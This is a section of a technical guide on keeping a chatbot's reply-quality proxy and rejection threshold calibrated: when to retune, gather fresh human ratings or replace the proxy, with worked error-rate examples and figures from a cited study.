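### When to retune, collect new ratings or replace the proxy

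For most chatbots, a fixed threshold with regular audits is more practical than a constantly updated one. How to respond to a problem depends on what has changed.

| What the operator finds | What to do |
|---|---|
| The proxy gives stored replies different scores | Rescore the calibration set and search for a new threshold, using the old human ratings |
| The chatbot, its instructions or its retry limit will change | Rate outputs from the new system and set a new threshold before release |
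| The logs change but the audit does not | Rate extra replies to the prompts that have become more common |
| The audit raises an alarm | Use a stricter threshold at once, then rate fresh outputs and search again |
| Raters score old replies differently | Agree on the standard and rate the calibration set again |
| No safe threshold accepts enough replies | Find out whether the proxy or the chatbot is at fault |

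When the chatbot or its users change, the operator should use only ratings from after the change, and needs enough of them. Saeed and colleagues reset thresholds with 160 labelled items per data source after updating their models. With a 10% error target, the larger model answered none of the bank customers' queries. It answered only 7% of the financial tweets, and 27% of those answers were wrong. Collecting 1,000 ratings through audits would take five weeks, so a separate round of rating is usually better.

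If the new threshold rejects too many replies, the formula for the minimum abstention rate can help the operator find out why. Suppose 8% of all replies are bad before filtering and the target is 5%. A perfect proxy would need to reject only about 3% of replies. If the search has plenty of ratings but the threshold still rejects 60%, the operator should look for a better proxy. If 40% of replies are bad, even a perfect proxy would have to reject 37%, so the chatbot itself needs to improve.

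The operator should compare a new proxy with the old one on the same fresh ratings. A comparison on too few ratings can miss a real improvement. Saeed and colleagues accepted an update to their model only if it did significantly better on 80 held-out items, and so rejected apparent gains of 2.5 to 7.5 percentage points on financial tweets in all three runs with the larger model. Using several hundred ratings, separate from those used to set the threshold, would make the choice more reliable.
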